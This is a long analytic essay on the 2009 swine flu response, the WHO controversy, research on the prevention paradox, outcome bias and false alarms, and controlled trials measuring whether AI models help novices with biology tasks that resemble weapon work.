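The best-known attack came from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national politicians from 47 countries that has no authority over WHO. Its rapporteur, the British Labour MP Paul Flynn, argued in *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010) that decisions by WHO and European authorities had distorted the priorities of public health services. PharmaTimes' *Pharma slammed over "the pandemic that never was"* quotes him calling the vaccination programme "placebo medicine on a large scale".

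On 24 June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe endorsed his conclusions. Sixty of the 62 votes were in favour, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review Advances* (2010). The Assembly (2010) claimed "overwhelming evidence" that WHO had vastly overrated the seriousness of the pandemic, and complained of wasted public money and unjustified fear.

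Flynn also called the 2009 outbreak "a pandemic that never really was". More than 214 countries and territories confirmed cases, so this is false if a pandemic is a new influenza spreading around the world. It is defensible only if a pandemic must also be severe, a condition that critics said WHO had quietly removed. On 4 May 2009, WHO did delete a statement that pandemics cause "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from its website, without telling readers.

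WHO's 1999 pandemic plan said that WHO would declare a pandemic when a new virus had spread between countries and was likely to cause serious illness and death in at least one part of the population. The 2005 plan already defined Phase 6 by transmission alone, although it allowed WHO to consider severity when choosing between earlier phases. Work on the 2009 version began in November 2007, and WHO invited public comments on a draft in late 2008, months before anyone knew of the swine flu virus. WHO therefore cannot have dropped the severity condition to fit swine flu. Swine flu might have met the 1999 condition anyway, because it was dangerous for pregnant women and some young adults.

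The definition mattered because, before 2009, several governments had signed dormant contracts with vaccine makers that would take effect if WHO declared Phase 6. Since the declaration did not indicate severity, it could commit a government to buying as much vaccine for a mild virus as for a lethal one. WHO was not solely to blame, because the governments had agreed to those terms.

In June 2010, Deborah Cohen of the BMJ, a medical journal, and Philip Carter of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that experts who helped write WHO's 2004 guidelines on pandemic vaccines and antiviral drugs had taken money from companies that made such drugs. WHO had not published these interests with the guidelines. It was also still refusing to name the members of the Emergency Committee, which had advised it on declaring the pandemic, so outsiders could not check their interests.

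### What the reviews conceded

Fineberg's committee reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence that companies had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's decisions. It had interviewed staff, advisers and company representatives, and WHO had given it unrestricted access to internal documents. The committee also argued that WHO had waited to declare Phase 6 until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable, which would be surprising if WHO had wanted to trigger contracts quickly.

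Finding no evidence of influence does not prove there was none, because an adviser can favour a company's products without being told to or leaving a written record. But company ties could have had little effect on the timing of the declaration, because Phase 6 required only that the virus was spreading in communities in two regions, and it was. They could have mattered more in 2004, when advisers had to judge how strongly to recommend that governments stockpile drugs.

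The committee accepted much of the other criticism. It said that WHO had no consistent measure of severity and that its six phases were needlessly complicated. WHO had invited suspicion by changing web pages without explanation and keeping its advisers' names secret. When it published the names in August 2010, five members of the Emergency Committee and one adviser to it turned out to have declared possible conflicts of interest. WHO had also consulted only part of the Emergency Committee before moving to Phase 5.

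Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant who had previously advised WHO, reached a similar verdict. In his *Pandemic Flu and Other Infectious Diseases Index*, Sandman (2014) calls the accusation of a fake pandemic absurd, but he thinks WHO helped it spread by refusing to admit that the pandemic was mild, that some descriptions had changed, and that people had legitimate concerns about conflicts of interest.

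The committee responded to the charge that WHO had exaggerated by saying that critics should rely only on what people knew at the time. That is the right standard, but the committee did not quite keep to it. Its most alarming evidence was a study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico, of whom 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those 58 died. The patients fell ill in the spring, but the study did not appear in a journal until October, long after governments had ordered vaccine. It also shows only how dangerous the virus was for people already in intensive care, not how many infected people would end up there.

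Hine judged the British response "proportionate and effective". She also conceded that officials tend to assume the worst in an emergency and spend accordingly. She recommended that ministers choose consciously between planning for the worst case and planning for the most likely outcome. Ministers had expected too much from models early on, when there was too little data for reliable modelling. Hine declined to say whether 750,000 was the right worst case for future plans, but asked ministers to decide whether they were willing to pay for the capacity to cope with it.

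### Why precautions do not explain the low toll

The vaccine came too late to explain why so few people died. Manufacturers grew the virus in chicken eggs, where it multiplied poorly, and the first doses were ready about five months after countries ordered them. Britain began vaccinating health workers and people at high risk on 21 October, and a dose takes about two weeks to give protection. By 29 October, Britain had recorded 137 deaths, 30% of the final total. It started vaccinating healthy young children on 19 November, and by 10 December it had recorded 62% of its deaths.

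The United States also ran short of vaccine. Sandman notes that officials had repeatedly predicted ample vaccine by mid-October, but the autumn wave peaked before most people could get a dose. In 2013, Rebekah Borse and colleagues at the CDC estimated that the American programme had prevented 700,000 to 1.5 million cases and 200 to 500 deaths. About 12,000 Americans died, so the vaccine prevented only about 2–4% of the deaths that would have occurred without it.

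Poland's health minister, Ewa Kopacz, refused to buy any pandemic vaccine because she objected to the manufacturers' terms. Poland confirmed fewer than 200 deaths among its 38 million people, a lower rate than Britain's. Polish doctors may have tested fewer patients, so the lower rate does not show that the vaccine was useless. But a pandemic as severe as Britain's worst-case scenario would have killed tens of thousands of Poles.

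Mexico closed its schools in late April 2009, and Gerardo Chowell and colleagues later estimated that the closures and other distancing measures had reduced transmission by 29–37%. Because the virus returned in the autumn, much of the benefit came from delaying infections.

The evidence on antiviral drugs is disputed. A 2014 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that oseltamivir (Tamiflu) shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. A study of about 29,000 hospital patients, published the same year and funded by Tamiflu's maker, Roche, found fewer deaths among those who had taken such drugs. Even if the drugs saved one in five of the patients who would otherwise have died, they could not account for a death toll less than a hundredth of the worst case.

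The death rate was low because the virus usually caused a mild illness and many older people, who are normally the most likely to die of influenza, had some immunity from exposure to related viruses decades earlier. Closing schools can reduce the number of people who catch a virus, but it did not give older people this immunity.

The pandemic's low death toll is strong evidence that the virus was never as dangerous as the worst case assumed, because the main precaution removed only a few per cent of the risk. In the dam example, a good repair had removed most of the risk, so ten quiet winters were weak evidence against the engineer. The pandemic warning was therefore largely a false alarm about severity, though it was correct about spread and the danger to younger people was real. The American estimates put the risk of death at 7 times that of a typical influenza season for children and 12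 times for working adults.

Luck may also have played some part. WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, said in August 2010 that the virus could have mutated into a more lethal form but had not. If such a mutation was likely, 2009 was partly a near miss, but nobody has shown that it was, so defenders of the response cannot assume it.

### Ordering vaccine before anyone knew

A decision that people had to make early can be justified even if the alarm turns out to be false. Anyone who wanted vaccine by the autumn of 2009 had to order it by early summer, when the severity of the virus was unknown. Suppose a minister in May thought there was one chance in twenty that the virus would kill 65,000 people, and expected vaccine to prevent a fifth of those deaths at a cost of £500 million. The order would save an average of 0.05 × 0.2 × 65,000 = 650 lives, at about £770,000 each. British transport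 officials were then willing to spend about £1.6 million to prevent one death on the roads, so the order was worth the money.

These probabilities are invented, and the result depends heavily on when the vaccine arrives. If it arrived too late to prevent more than 3% of deaths, as in the United States, the same order would save about 98 lives on average, at more than £5 million each. The weakest assumption behind the orders may therefore have been the promised delivery date, which did not depend on how dangerous the virus was.

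The decision also looked different by October, when the worst case was 1,000 deaths. Vaccine that prevented a fifth of them would save at most 200 lives, at £2.5 million each. A government was better off if its contract let it cancel part of its order at that point. Tests had also shown that most people needed one dose instead of two, so even a government that had judged the threat perfectly could have ended up with twice the vaccine it needed.

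Britain's response cost £1.2 billion, of which £1 billion went on drugs, according to Digital Health's *Hine calls for evaluation of flu line* (2010). The government had spent more than half of the £1.2 billion preparing for a pandemic before the virus appeared. It would be unfair to count that spending as a reaction to swine flu, and some of the stock could have been used in another pandemic.

Unneeded precautions can also do harm. When Chan declared the pandemic over on 10 August 2010, she praised the vaccine's safety record. Two weeks later, Finland suspended use of Pandemrix, one of the main vaccines used in Europe, after doctors saw a rise in narcolepsy among vaccinated children. A later English study estimated about one extra case for every 55,000 doses given to children. That risk would be acceptable against a virus as deadly as the one of 1918, but it is much harder to justify for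 a healthy child in the winter of 2009.

### The American campaign of 1976

American officials had faced a similar choice in 1976. In February, a young soldier died of a swine influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and tests suggested that about 230 others there had caught it. Experts feared a return of the 1918 virus, and in March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The campaign began in October and reached more than 40 million people in ten weeks. The government stopped it in December because some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. There was about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

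The 1976 virus never spread beyond Fort Dix, so the warning that year was a false alarm. In 2009 a pandemic did occur, but it was mild. Officials in 1976 also had more time to learn whether a pandemic was coming. They still began vaccinating in October, after the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak.

Harvey Fineberg studied that decision too, more than thirty years before he led the WHO review. He and the political scientist Richard Neustadt argued in a 1978 report for the US health secretary that officials had bundled separate decisions. Officials could have ordered the vaccine in March, stored it, and decided in the autumn whether to use it. Instead they committed in March to both buying and using it, without saying what evidence would make them stop. The dormant contracts of 2009 repeated part of this mistake by tying purchases to a signal that did not measure severity.

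### How WHO changed its alerts

Fineberg's committee had asked for simpler phases and a measure of severity. In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with four (interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition). It also told countries to base their actions on their own risk assessments rather than the global phase, which made it harder for a single WHO announcement to trigger spending everywhere. In 2017 it published a method for judging severity separately from the phases, based on how easily a virus spreads, how ill it makes people, and how much it strains health services and society.

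Other recommendations took longer to carry out. In CIDRAP's *Fineberg: 5 years after H1N1, world still not ready for pandemic*, Fineberg said he knew of no steps towards the emergency fund his committee had proposed. WHO set one up in 2015, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa.

In 2024, governments amended the International Health Regulations, the treaty under which WHO declares emergencies, to add a higher level called a "pandemic emergency". An outbreak qualifies only if it spreads widely and also overwhelms health systems and seriously disrupts societies or economies, or is at high risk of doing so. Swine flu probably would not have qualified in June 2009, because WHO was saying then that health services in most countries were coping. The new level is close to the definition Flynn wanted, although he lost the argument about what the definition had been.

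### Roselyne Bachelot and the French masks

In France, the criticism fell on the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, who in the summer of 2009 ordered 94 million doses of vaccine for a country of about 65 million people. Experts then expected everyone to need two doses, so the order would have covered only 47 million people. But the government organised vaccination in special centres and at first left out family doctors, and fewer than one person in ten were vaccinated. In January 2010 Bachelot cancelled 50 million doses. Both houses of parliament held inquiries, and her name became shorthand for wasteful precaution.

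At the end of 2009, France also held about a billion surgical masks and several hundred million FFP2 masks, which filter the air more thoroughly and protect health workers. It had bought most of these masks in the years before swine flu because of bird flu. When COVID-19 arrived early in 2020, the national stockpile had about 117 million surgical masks for adults and no FFP2 masks. Hospitals ran short within weeks, and many French commentators concluded that Bachelot had been right and that the ridicule had frightened her successors out of spending on preparedness.

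The ridicule probably made it easier to let the stock shrink, but the decisions that shrank it also had other causes. In 2011 France's public health council advised using FFP2 masks mainly for staff at high risk of infection. A 2013 government doctrine then made employers, including hospitals, responsible for protecting their own workers, and the state stopped replacing its FFP2 masks as they expired. Many hospitals did not build up stocks of their own, and nobody checked that they had. The agency in charge of the stockpile also had its budget cut, and in 2016 it became part of a larger public health body.

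The surgical masks lasted longer, and France still had about 750 million at the end of 2017. The following year, tests showed that most of the older ones did not meet current standards, and the government began to destroy them. An expert group had estimated that a serious pandemic would require about a billion masks, but the health ministry ordered at most 100 million replacements.

The United States is a partial test of the political explanation. It handed out about 85 million N95 respirators, the American equivalent of FFP2 masks, from its national stockpile during the 2009 pandemic and never fully replaced them. Yet Americans had complained that year about too little vaccine, and no US health secretary was widely ridiculed for buying too much. Stockpiles therefore run down even without a scandal, because masks expire and other purchases are always more urgent. In France, the largest fall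 in surgical masks came eight years after Bachelot left the health ministry, when officials knew that most of the stock was unusable and chose to replace only a fraction of it.

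## Whether prevention and false alarms cost warners their credibility

Bachelot's reputation suffered after a mild pandemic, but one minister's experience cannot show how people usually judge a warning when little harm follows. Writers on the prevention paradox mostly argue from individual cases like this, as Tabarrok did with ozone in his Marginal Revolution post. *Mechanics of Pandemics* (2026) calls the paradox "structurally inevitable". A severe virus can overwhelm hospitals while only a small share of the population has it, so a government has to keep infections rare to protect them. Most people then know few patients, and some judge the danger from an online personality who had a mild case. This explains how people could mistake successful prevention for a false alarm, but not how many do or whether they blame whoever gave the warning.

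Very few experiments have directly addressed those questions. Researchers know much more about elections, near misses and weather warnings, because floods and storms recur often enough for researchers to count people's responses.

### How people judge a precaution afterwards

The most direct test appears in *When You Do It Right, It Looks Like You’re Overreacting*, from the Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit. Participants rated interventions against bad events that might happen. Before they knew the outcome, they rated every intervention as an overreaction on average, though less of one when the event was likely. Participants who learned that the event had not happened still called the intervention an overreaction. Only those who learned that the event had happened despite the intervention called it appropriate.

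This result supports part of the paradox but contradicts the usual story, in which people accept a precaution and then turn against it when nothing happens. These participants thought the precautions were excessive from the start, and only a disaster changed their minds. They were also rating the response rather than the threat, and someone can believe the dam was dangerously cracked and still think £2 million was too much to spend on it.

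Psychologists have long known that people judge decisions by their results. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and money gambles. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would extend the man's life expectancy by five years, but it killed 8% of patients. Students rated the doctor's decision more highly when they read that the patient had survived than when they read that he had died, although the doctor had known the same facts in both versions. The students Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings. In 2023, Gilad Feldman and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 692 online participants and found a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for a psychology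 experiment.

Outcome bias seems to predict the opposite of the prevention paradox, because people who like decisions that end well should admire a council whose dam held. A further result from the gambles may explain why they don't. Students thought better of a choice when the option the gambler had rejected turned out badly. After ten quiet winters, doing nothing looks as if it would have turned out well, so the repair looks like a waste, whereas after a flood that comes despite the repair, doing nothing looks terrible. On this reading, people judge a precaution mainly by what they infer from the outcome about the alternative, and when a precaution succeeds, they can't see the harm it prevented. The explanation fits both sets of experiments, but neither was designed to test it.

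### What voters reward

The best-known evidence on whether voters reward prevention comes from American elections. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending in about 3,100 counties with votes for the president's party in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They controlled for the lasting characteristics of each county and for national conditions in each year, so their estimates depend on changes within counties.

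Voters rewarded relief spending. An increase from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in a county, and the government was in effect spending about $27,000 for each extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable electoral benefit. Its estimated effect was −0.136, with a standard error of 0.104, compared with 0.454 for relief. The 95% range for preparedness, roughly −0.34 to 0.07, rules out a reward anywhere near as large as the one for relief.

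The missing reward matters because preparedness appears to work. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. These are averages, and an additional project would probably prevent less damage per dollar. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief.

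Healy and Malhotra mention, as a possible reason why voters don't reward prevention, that people who see no flood may decide the flood defences were unnecessary. They do not test this, and their other results suggest a different explanation. Relief spending won votes only when the money went directly to individuals, not when it went to shared needs such as clearing debris. Voters could see the debris, so disbelief in the threat cannot explain why they did not reward that spending. They may prefer direct payments, or may not notice who paid for the clearing.

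They also checked some simpler explanations. Voters ignored even preparedness projects that began and ended within one president's term, so confusion about which president deserved the credit was probably not the main reason. Voters also responded no more to large projects than to small ones. But the researchers had no measure of news coverage and could not tell how many voters had heard of the projects.

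Results from one programme suggest that publicity may matter. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and brought local businesses and community leaders into the planning. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democratic vote changed by 1.9 percentage points more in the party's favour in those communities than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, since the communities may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme was credited with limiting the damage from that earthquake.

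In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) object that election results cannot show what voters want, because voters cannot reward spending they have never heard about. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and asked whether government should give priority to disaster prevention or relief. Prevention was preferred by 69% and relief by 20%, and even among Republicans and people who distrusted the government, a majority chose prevention. Respondents also rated hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Raising spending on prevention improved a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as raising spending on relief.

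People may judge a hypothetical governor more generously than a real one who has raised their taxes, so Gilens and colleagues looked for state ballot measures devoted to disaster preparedness between 1990 and 2022. Of the 11 that legislatures had put to voters at general elections, 82% passed, compared with 75% of all measures referred in this way over a similar period. With only 11 cases, one more defeat would have put the pass rate slightly below average, so the comparison shows only that preparedness measures are not unusually unpopular.

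The timing of some of these votes also makes prevention look more popular than it usually is. In 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, California approved $4.1 billion for flood control with 64% of the vote. Healy and Malhotra doubt that concern raised by a disaster lasts. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked different questions, which exaggerates the fall, but the wording probably doesn't account for all of it.

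*Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann, 2023) comes closest to testing whether the problem is that people can't see what would have happened without prevention. Hartmann interviewed 810 people in 36 villages in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year. Each person made six choices between two imaginary candidates for parliament, after hearing how the candidates had handled a recent flood. The descriptions randomly varied whether a candidate had worked hard on a preparedness plan and whether the plan had limited the damage.

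In Hartmann's experiment, villagers gave less credit for work on preparedness than for work on relief. But when they learned that a preparedness plan had limited the damage, they valued this about as much as a candidate's donation to the village. Hartmann concludes that voters want prevention but doubt that it will work. However, the interviewer told villagers that the plan had limited the damage, while real politicians have to persuade voters of this against opponents who say the money was wasted.

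The three studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because voters had different information in each.

| Study | What voters knew about the preparedness | Whether a disaster struck | Reward compared with relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healy and Malhotra | Whatever they had happened to notice | Yes, in 95% of cases | None detected |
| Gilens and colleagues | That a governor had paid for it | Not mentioned | Larger |
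| Hartmann, on effort | That a candidate had worked on a plan | Yes, a flood | Smaller |
| Hartmann, on results | That the plan had limited the damage | Yes, a flood | About the same |

No row describes voters who know about a precaution and then see no disaster, which is the situation in the prevention paradox. Nearly all the American counties had suffered some damage in the three years before each election, and every Malawian candidate had faced a flood. These studies therefore concern gratitude for reducing a harm that visibly occurred, and a politician who prevents the whole event has a harder case to make.

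Evidence from other countries is also mixed. Morvan and Paty (2024), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, found that French mayors were less likely to win re-election after a natural disaster, and that prevention plans reduced the harm to town budgets but won no votes. Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez, in *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, are more hopeful. They studied a programme that helped households in Mexico City withstand water shortages, where people can see for themselves whether their taps run dry less often.

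Politicians may also underestimate how much voters value prevention. Gilens and colleagues cite research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that state legislators wrongly thought their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Legislators who expect no credit for a flood wall have little reason to publicise it, and voters won't give them credit if they never hear about it.

### Escapes that make people careless or careful

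A near miss, in which only luck prevented harm, misleads people in a different way. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked business students, NASA staff and space contractors to assess an imaginary manager who had rushed a spacecraft launch and skipped checks on a possible flaw. In one version, the craft worked. In another, the flaw caused a fault, but the sun's position happened to let the craft send its data anyway. In a third, the sun was in the wrong position and the craft was lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the trouble-free mission, even though the near miss had exposed his mistake. Participants with experience in the space industry made the same error.

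In experiments published in 2011, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that people who read that they had come through earlier storms unharmed were less likely to buy flood insurance, or to leave home before a hurricane, than people who read nothing about earlier storms.

Some of that response could be reasonable, because a house that has survived three hurricanes may be stronger than most. But the researchers varied the stated probability of damage in the evacuation experiment, and the earlier escape still had a strong effect. For that response to be reasonable, participants would have had to believe that their imaginary house was safer than the stated probability implied.

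In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), the same researchers showed that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. People took more risks when the description suggested that a disaster had simply not occurred, but took more precautions when it included a sign of how close the disaster had come, such as damage next door. The pattern appeared in decisions about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water oil drilling.

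This is the strongest evidence that the explanation of a non-event matters, because the participants had escaped harm in both versions. An official who wants people to stay careful may therefore be tempted to describe every quiet year as a narrow escape, and the experiments suggest that many people will believe her, whether or not she is right. Chan invited people to see the mild pandemic this way when she said that swine flu might mutate.

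People may also relax before any outcome because they have protection. In *The insurance effect*, Israelis who possessed gas masks thought a missile attack less likely, although a mask cannot influence an enemy's decision to fire. The idea built on a 2008 experiment in which train commuters who were reminded of their insurance thought misfortune less likely. *Magical thinking in predictions of negative events* repeated that experiment with Dutch psychology students and found no significant difference. Commuters and students differ in age and in how much they have to insure, so this result does not rule out the effect, but the evidence is too uncertain to rely on when explaining why the public dismisses a threat.

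People can also abandon precautions without doubting the threat. *Learn or React* models people who know exactly how likely they are to fall ill but are unsure whether a preventive measure works. They use the measure only if their confidence in it is above some threshold, and in the model the number of users will probably shrink over time. No preventive measure works every time, and each failure can push a few users below the threshold. Once they stop, they get no further experience of the measure that might restore their confidence. Vaccination could fall in such a population because people had lost confidence in the vaccine, even though they feared the disease as much as ever, and a health official could easily mistake this for the prevention paradox.

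### The cry-wolf effect

False alarms would damage warners most directly if they made people stop responding to warnings. This cry-wolf effect is easiest to study with tornadoes, because American forecasters issue thousands of tornado warnings and about three-quarters are false alarms.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places where a higher or lower share of past warnings had been false. They allowed for other differences between the tornadoes and the places they hit. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more. This suggests that residents had learned to ignore warnings, but Simmons and Sutter did not measure whether people took shelter, and an area with many false alarms might be dangerous for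 some other reason that their data did not capture.

Survey results conflict on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. Joseph Trainor and colleagues reported in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, which supports the cry-wolf explanation. But residents' estimates of how often warnings were false were unrelated to the actual rate. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto found the same mismatch in 2019, in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states. In their data, the actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were more common said they were more likely to take shelter.

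It is unclear how the false alarm rate could make residents ignore warnings if they do not know how often their local warnings are false. They may be reacting to a few memorable false alarms, or something else about those counties may explain both the false alarms and the deaths. The surveys have an equally serious weakness, since people who say they would go down to the cellar may stay on the porch when a warning comes. Casualty figures measure a more important outcome than survey answers do, but they are less useful for explaining why it happens.

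People have good reason to resent a false alarm about a hurricane, because evacuating takes days and costs money. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed people in South Carolina after two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, threatened the state in 1996 but came ashore in North Carolina. Few of them had let the false alarm over Bertha influence their decision about Fran. The forecasters' reputation may have survived because people could see from the news that the hurricane was real and had hit somewhere else.

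Experiments can test whether false alarms cause people to lose trust in warnings. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants decide, with advice from a computer aid, whether to salt a town's roads on a series of simulated winter nights. Salting cost money, but failing to salt before a freeze brought a much larger penalty. Participants trusted the aid less and made worse decisions when it gave more false alarms, but slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often they followed its advice.

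False alarms do reduce trust in a warner, but one extra false alarm probably does not reduce it much. Some loss of trust is also reasonable. If the share of false warnings rises from 75% to 85%, the chance that a warning precedes a tornado falls from 25% to 15%, so a resident has good reason to take each warning less seriously. It would still be a mistake for her to ignore a 15% chance, because walking downstairs takes a few minutes and staying in bed could kill her.

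### Threats that come once in a generation

Tornado researchers can count false alarms because taking shelter does not stop a tornado, so anyone can check afterwards whether one touched down. Repairing software or banning CFCs, by contrast, removes the harm itself, so a successful warning, like a false alarm, can be followed by no harm. If people count prevented harms as false alarms, a warner who was right will lose trust just as one who was wrong does. SSRC's participants made a judgement of this kind when they called successful interventions overreactions. But none of these experiments measured whether people who had seen a successful prevention went on to distrust the warner or ignored their next warning, so whether prevention reduces warners' credibility is still an open question.

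The findings on outcome bias probably apply to rare threats, because the bias has appeared in judgments about medical decisions, gambles and spacecraft, and does not depend on repetition. The near-miss results may apply even more strongly. Someone who has lived through ten hurricanes can compare an official's account of the latest one with her own experience. Almost nobody has comparable experience of a severe pandemic, so if a feared outbreak does little harm, the public's view of it will depend heavily on who explains it first. However, this extrapolates from experiments in which people made choices about imaginary storms.

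The cry-wolf findings are harder to apply to emerging threats. LeClerc and Joslyn's participants received advice night after night and soon learned how good it was, while American officials issued major warnings about swine influenza in 1976 and 2009. More than two in five Americans alive in 2009 were born after the 1976 warning and could not have learned from that mistake directly, although journalists and officials remembered it. A single false alarm might matter less than in the laboratory, because people forget it, or more, because it is the only example they have. It might also reduce trust in the same source's warnings about other threats, an effect that tornado studies cannot measure.

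The voters in the election studies already accepted that the threat was real, whether it was flooding in Malawi's Shire valley or hurricanes in the United States. Even so, the Americans did not reward preparedness, and the Malawians gave less credit for it than for relief. A politician who prepares for an unfamiliar threat also has to convince voters that it existed.

A dramatic threat can encourage too much prevention. After the attacks of September 2001, American governments spent heavily on airport security, and Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters' demands may have led them to spend too much. Managers before 2000 also had more to fear from doing too little about Y2K than from doing too much. In both cases people could easily picture the failure and knew whom they would blame for it.

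## What trials of AI help with biological weapons have measured

Researchers can test whether AI models would help someone make a biological weapon, though more crudely than engineers tested computers for the Year 2000 bug. They let some people use a model, give others only the internet, and compare how well the two groups perform tasks that resemble part of making a weapon. In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI did no better on the main measure than novices without it. In trials that used written plans and computer-based tasks, people with AI usually did much better.

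### How a trial measures uplift

Uplift is how much an AI model increases a person's ability to do a harmful task, compared with other resources such as the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) uses nearly the same definition and counts search engines, published research and online forums among those resources. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) A model that tells someone what he could have found in a library provides almost no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

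To measure uplift, researchers randomly assign people to a group with AI or a group without it. The two groups should then be about equally able, so if one does better by more than chance would explain, the AI is the likely reason. Researchers often report a risk ratio, which is the share of the AI group that succeeded divided by the share of the other group that did. If 20 of 100 people succeed with AI and 10 of 100 succeed without it, the risk ratio is 2. Some researchers instead report an odds ratio, which in this example is 2.25, because the odds of success are 20 to 80 with AI and 10 to 90 without it. An odds ratio always makes an effect look larger than a risk ratio does, so a risk ratio from one trial can't be compared directly with an odds ratio from another.

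Nobody can directly test whether AI helps people make biological weapons, because any participant who succeeded would have made one. Researchers use harmless laboratory work, written plans or difficult biology questions instead. None of these tests shows whether someone could also obtain the materials, avoid the police and keep going for months. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also counts working faster as uplift, which can't be measured by recording only who finished.

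### Two studies from 2024

For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had small teams write plans for an attack, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. Experts rated how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. RAND, the research institute that published the study, concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of an attack.

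OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI called the result "at most a mild uplift".

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) warned policymakers not to treat either study as conclusive. RAND's study had only 15 teams of three people, so it would probably have detected only a very large effect. Neither study tested laboratory work, and both used models that are now several generations old.

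### Eight weeks at the bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the laboratory trial two years later, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 of them AI models and the internet, and the other 76 only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Each task came with a goal but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

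Participants in the AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and o3. They asked an average of about 23 questions a day.

Hong and colleagues' main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut a novice's chances to about a quarter, more than doubled them, or had any effect in between.

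The range is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In a companion survey, biologists and experienced forecasters expected 12% without AI and 27% with it. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

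So the trial could easily have missed an effect that would worry a security official. Still, the forecasts implied that AI would add 15 percentage points to the success rate, and a rough calculation from the published numbers puts the largest plausible gain at about 6 points. The models could have doubled a novice's small chance of success, but they did not make many novices competent at laboratory work within eight weeks.

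The AI group tended to do better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a gap just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger and statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%). The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people in the AI group than in the internet group had completed the step.

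Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that it helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, the upper limit of the range makes a tenfold effect on such tasks very unlikely for these people and these models.

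Participants who had AI had a lower opinion of it by the end of the trial than at the start, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. A video can show what healthy cells look like much better than a paragraph of text can.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice

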